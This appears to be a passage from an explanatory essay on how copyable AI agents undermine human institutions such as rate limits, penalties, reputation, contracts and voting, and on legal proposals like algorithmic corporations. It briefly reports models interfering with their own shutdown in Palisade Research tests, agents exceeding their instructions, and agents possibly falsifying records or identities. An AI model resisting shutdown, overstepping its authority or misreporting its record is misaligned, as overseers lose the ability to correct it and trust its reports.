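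The price service could test all three elements together. It would put newcomers with blank memories into the groups that keep to 20 and 17 requests, and leave both numbers out of every shared file. After a week, it would move each newcomer, with its memory intact, to a new group that had never heard of a limit. If the newcomers still kept to their first group's number, they would have retained what they learned. If the other agents in the new group began to keep to it too, the newcomers would have passed it on. Until agents pass such a test, a service that wants newcomers to respect its limit should put the limit in a file that every agent reads.

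## Which human institutions fail when agents can be copied?

A shop that wants another experienced agent can copy the one it has, memory included, instead of relying on other agents to teach a newcomer. If the price service's limit of 20 requests a minute applies to each agent, the copy may send 20 of its own. Suppose one of the three shops makes a copy. With every agent still within its limit, the service then receives 80 requests a minute instead of 60 and answers a third of them. The shop with two agents gets 13.3 answers a minute and the other shops get 6.7 each, whereas each used to get 10.

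The limit counts agents in the way that human rules count people. Counting people works because nobody can produce another adult overnight.

### What human institutions assume

A plumber remains the same person for life and can't pass on a skill without months of teaching. Customers can't read the plumber's mind, so they rely on promises and past work, and the plumber has savings and a reputation to lose. Gurney and Morstatter argue that a contract for services bundles things that naturally go together in such a person: a lasting identity, a skill, the duty to do the job, control over how to do it, liability and the right to payment. Engineers can separate all of these in an AI agent. They can copy an agent's skill without copying its bank account, create an agent for a single task, and pay somebody else for its work.

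It may be unclear what counts as "the agent". Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that someone copying an agent can copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. An owner can also replace the model, the instructions and the memory one at a time, until only the original agent's name is left.

### Penalties and reputations that agents can escape

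If the service suspends a cheating agent for a day, the agent's shop should lose 14,400 answers, at 10 a minute. But if the shop can delete the agent and register a copy under a new name within a minute, it loses only 10. Cheating gains an agent up to 2.5 answers a minute, so the shop can come out ahead if the service takes five minutes to catch it. A week's suspension would deter no better, because the shop could escape it the same way and still lose only 10 answers.

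Punishing the agent itself raises a different problem, which Arbel and colleagues explain with twins called Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If both twins are happy when either succeeds, punishing one still achieves nothing, and Anna may confess to protect Betty. The law would have to treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one. Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair, depending on whether each copy cares which of them reaches the goal.

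There is a little evidence on whether AI models care about their copies. Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. Some interfered more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models care about their copies. However, the added wording also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, and models often react to changes in wording.

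A Brazilian court once ordered two identical twins to both pay child support, because a DNA test couldn't show which of them was the father and neither would admit it. If a court couldn't tell which copy of a popular AI model had caused harm, holding the owners of every copy liable would punish thousands of people who had nothing to do with it.

Reputation fails for the same reason as suspension, since an agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. A good record is also less informative than it seems, because the owner of a translation agent with 1,000 satisfied customers can switch it to a cheaper model under the same name, and ten copies can all claim the same record. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might erase or falsify their records, and ask whether agents should be free to sell them. If agents could sell their records, they would have a reason to protect a valuable name,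 but customers would have to find out whether an agent had earned its record or bought it.

Charging a deposit for each new name would make both tricks more expensive. Honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

### Contracts and votes that multiply

Suppose a shop hires an agent to translate a catalogue for $20, and the agent splits into two copies to work faster. Both remember making the deal. If both finish the job, both may claim the $20, and if neither does, each can blame the other. Companies also split, but through a legal procedure that creditors can check, whereas an agent can split in seconds without telling anyone.

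Copying an agent can also multiply its permissions. An owner who allows an agent to spend $100 may end up allowing $400 if the agent splits into four and every branch keeps the original permission. A check on any one branch would find nothing wrong. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, argue that the permissions of all branches running at the same time must therefore be considered together. Under this approach, the four branches would share the original $100.

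Majority voting can fail when each copy of an agent gets a vote. Suppose ten agents approve a rule by 6 votes to 4. Before a second vote, three of the four opponents each make one copy, and the rule loses by 7 votes to 6, although no agent has changed its mind. If the majority responds by copying its own members, the result will depend on which side can afford more computing time.

Splitting an agent's vote between it and its copies would solve this. If an agent and its copy get half a vote each, the four opponents still have four votes between them, however often they copy themselves. Giving each owner one vote would also work. On Moltbook, where about 17,000 owners once had some 1.5 million agents, the electorate would have been very different under that rule than under one vote per agent. But splitting votes requires a reliable record of which agents are copies, and giving votes to owners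 requires a reliable record of owners, since a shop could otherwise invent owners to get more votes.

Copying causes less trouble for institutions that count something scarce. Copying an agent doesn't copy the money in its account or the computing time it needs, so escrow works the same way however many copies of itself a worker agent makes.

### One copy under three sets of rules

Even a perfect record of who copied whom doesn't determine what a copy owes or owns. Gurney and Morstatter demonstrated this with a simulation in which 16 providers plan routes for eight customers. The customers post 64 tasks and set aside payment for each in advance. Every provider's planning program has one exact copy, which makes 32 planners, but there are only four computing slots for the tasks.

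The researchers ran this scenario under three sets of rules.

| | New suppliers | Licensed capacity | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copy is | An independent provider | Extra capacity that belongs to the original provider | A successor to the original provider |
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who has the duty to do a task | The planner that takes it | A temporary executor, which then disappears | The provider and its successor jointly |
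| Who gets paid | The planner that does the task | The original provider | Whichever of the two does the task |
| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary executors without accounts | 40 |

The 24 participants under the licensing rules are the 16 original providers and the eight customers. The other two sets of rules add the 16 copies. A successor also takes over the original provider's standing commitment to serve, but not its money.

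All three versions completed every task, and their technical records were identical. In every version, each task was given the same planning capacity, followed the same route, passed the same check and finished at the same time. An engineer who saw only those records couldn't tell which rules were in force.

Participants could tell from their accounts whether a copy is a new supplier, licensed capacity or a successor. Suppose that each task pays one credit and that a provider and its copy do two tasks each, which is the average. If the copy is a new supplier or a successor, each of them earns two credits. If the copy is licensed capacity, the provider earns all four. A successor differs from a new supplier because it shares each debt with the provider, and either can settle the debt for both by doing the task.

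All three versions ran on the same underlying program, which makes their matching records less surprising. Gurney and Morstatter claim only that the three sets of rules are coherent enough to run. They used a separate program to check that each version had followed its own rules. No task failed and the providers started with empty accounts, so the simulation did not test what happens to an unmet duty or an existing balance. It also provides no evidence about which rules are more efficient or give agents better incentives.

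The difference would be clearer if a task failed. Suppose a planner sends a lorry to the wrong town. If the copy is a new supplier, the customer can claim against it, but it may have no money. Under the licensing rules, the duty belonged to an executor that had no account and no longer exists, so customers would want a further rule making the provider responsible. Under the succession rules, the customer could presumably claim against the original provider, which shares the duty.

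Gurney and Morstatter found human parallels for parts of the succession rules, such as the laws on dividing a company, but none for the rules as a whole. A partnership comes fairly close, since several partners can owe a client the same duty. But partners agree to join, while a successor shares the duty from the moment it exists.

### A chart of possible institutions

Gurney and Morstatter propose a chart of nine features for comparing such arrangements. The table puts their questions in simpler words and applies them to the simulation.

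| Feature | Question | How the three versions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Which roles exist, and who fills them when? | The copy is a supplier, a licensed skill or a successor |
| Rights | Who has which claims, duties and powers? | One party holds the duty and the payment claim, two parties divide them, or a group shares the duty |
| Allocation | What decides who gets what? | No difference |
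| Information | Who learns what, and what force does it have? | Only as needed to record the other differences |
| Timing | Which deadlines and durations apply? | Executors last for one task |
| Lasting facts | What does the system keep or update? | Successors keep commitments but not balances |
| Procedure | Who can start, block, contest or complete a change? | Only as needed to carry out the other differences |
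| Value | In which units do participants measure and settle debts? | No difference |
| Outside links | Which other institutions recognise or overrule this one? | None in any version |

On this chart, a name such as "auction" covers a whole region. Sealed-bid and open auctions can have the same allocation rule but differ in what bidders know about one another. Barter, unlike a gift, requires something in return, and a sale for money adds a common unit. The chart also has unnamed combinations between these regions, and a designer could search them for arrangements that suit agents.

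Gurney and Morstatter argue that human institutions are a small sample of the possible ones. Every society in history has consisted of humans with much the same abilities. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota gave this view some formal support in 1998, when he showed that a sufficiently complete memory can replace money. If everyone could check what everyone else had given and received, they could reward generous people without using coins. Money therefore partly makes up for limits on what people can remember and verify, and agents may not have the same limits.

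A large space of possible institutions may contain few useful ones. The chart separates three questions: whether the rules are coherent, whether agents with particular abilities could run them, and whether the results would be good. The simulation answers the first question for three cases and the second for one simple set of abilities. Gurney and Morstatter accept that a search may keep returning to familiar institutions, which would suggest that those institutions solve problems that agents have too. They derived their chart from human institutions, so it may leave out features that matter only for agents.

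### Making agents fit existing law

Other researchers would keep the human institutions and make agents easier to count. Hadfield and Koh point out that law had to create human identities as well. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and men in ancient Athens had to be registered citizens before they could own land or use the courts.

One option is to register every agent to a person or company legally accountable for it. A suspension would then apply to the owner, however many copies the owner ran. Hadfield and Koh's main doubt is that the law rarely holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control, and agents increasingly receive very general instructions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that an owner needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Agents have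 already exceeded their instructions in well-publicised cases, so an owner who can't limit or revoke an agent's authority is taking a known risk.

Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must be able to trace an agent's actions to a human, which they call "thin" identity. But owners can't watch every decision, so they also want "thick" identity, which means identifying groups of agents with stable, shared goals that legal penalties can influence. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

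1. The owners register the company, disclose who they are and give it assets.
2. An AI manager receives a digital key that lets it act for the company.
3. The manager gives other agents narrower permissions, such as a right to spend up to $100.
4. Banks and customers check each permission against a public registry before they deal with an agent.
5. If an agent with a valid permission causes harm, the company is responsible, even if that agent no longer exists.

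A customer's contract would be with the company, so it wouldn't matter if the company's agents split. Copying would also take resources, because a new copy would have only the money and computing time that the manager gave it. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to give broad powers only to agents that share their goals. Companies whose managers choose badly would run out of money and close.

This part of the argument is plausible but untested, and a badly run company could do a lot of damage before it closed. Arbel and colleagues would also limit the owners' liability by default. If a company with $1,000 causes $50,000 of harm, its victims may lose $49,000 unless a court makes the owners pay, which courts sometimes do when a company has too little capital. An owner might therefore set up a hundred companies with little money in each. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and capital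 requirements to discourage this, but these would have to be high enough to stop owners from treating companies as disposable.

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" that AI agents could run. According to La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, said such a company would answer for its obligations with its own assets, as ordinary companies do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

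In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues support the idea but say the bill's disclosure rule would label the company without restraining it. The company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name, but the bill has no agent registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners. A victim might therefore never find out which company's agents caused the harm.

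In August, Patricia Bullrich, the government's leader in the Senate, announced that each automated company would need a responsible person, either a human or a legal person (iProfesional, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026). Since a legal person can be another company, the victim might have to trace responsibility through one more company to reach a human. A later iProfesional report, *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, describes the bill as still under discussion and open to change.

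Blycha and colleagues would go further and check legal authority each time an agent acts. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would also have a "smart legal instrument", a contract that software can evaluate whenever the agent acts and that can take account of the laws in force at the time. Current protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to place an order, but not whether the person who gave that permission had the authority to give it, or who is responsible if the order goes wrong.

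The proposal also covers agents that other agents create, including copies. An unregistered copy would still be outside the system, so banks and platforms would have to refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice among their open questions.

### Can agents' rules have force without human law?

Some institutions for AI agents can enforce their rules without a court, because software controls many of the things agents want. A price service can withhold answers, and an escrow program can hold back a payment. Hadfield and Koh note that human traders also relied heavily on private records and closed clubs before modern regulators existed.

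Agents may be able to make binding promises that people can't, because one program can read another. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz about a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player instead submits a program that defects, the other program defects too, so the player gains nothing by defecting. This would be hard with language models, because nobody can reliably work out a model's intentions from its billions of numbers. An agent would also have to prove that the program it had shown was the one it was running.

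Private arrangements like these are weakest for people who don't take part in them. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who never had a chance to check its reputation. They add that agents may lie about who they are, and that some customers prefer a supplier nobody can trace. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that training an agent to follow its developers' values doesn't assure anyone else that a human will answer for what the agent does.

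The systems that enforce agents' rules also depend on human law, because they run on computers that someone owns. In Gurney and Morstatter's simulation, a successor's duties have force only while the program runs. If a real operator deleted the accounts, the agents would need someone with legal standing to complain on their behalf. Boer and Sileno's idea of anchoring, taken from a 2026 chapter by Noriega, Padget and Verhagen, applies here. An agent institution can control the answers, access and deposits inside its own system, but it needs human courts and property law to recover money from an owner who leaves or to compensate a stranger. Gurney and Morstatter leave open which outside institutions would have to recognise an agent's position before its claims had any force.

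### Changing the agents or the institutions

The best reason to fit agents into existing law is that it protects people who know nothing about how the agents work. A bank or a court already knows how to deal with a company that has a name, owners and assets. But every agent then needs credentials and every business needs to check them, which may be too much for an agent that does jobs for $2. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with areas such as finance and healthcare.

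New institutions could make better use of copying. The licensing rules let 16 providers expand without customers having to assess 16 more suppliers, and a shared duty gives a customer someone to turn to when one copy fails. But nobody has tested these rules with agents that try to exploit them, and outsiders may not understand what they have agreed to.

The two approaches are compatible inside a single company. An A-corp could let its agents share duties or license their skills however worked best, while customers dealt only with the company. The approaches conflict when one company sells a copy of its agent to another. Ordinary company law would normally leave the first company's debts with that company, but under the succession rules the copy would still share them. The companies could agree to that in a contract, but if they didn't, a court would have to decide whether the copy has a duty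 because of its origin.

The price service can avoid that question by applying the limit of 20 requests to each shop and letting the shop divide them among as many copies as it likes.
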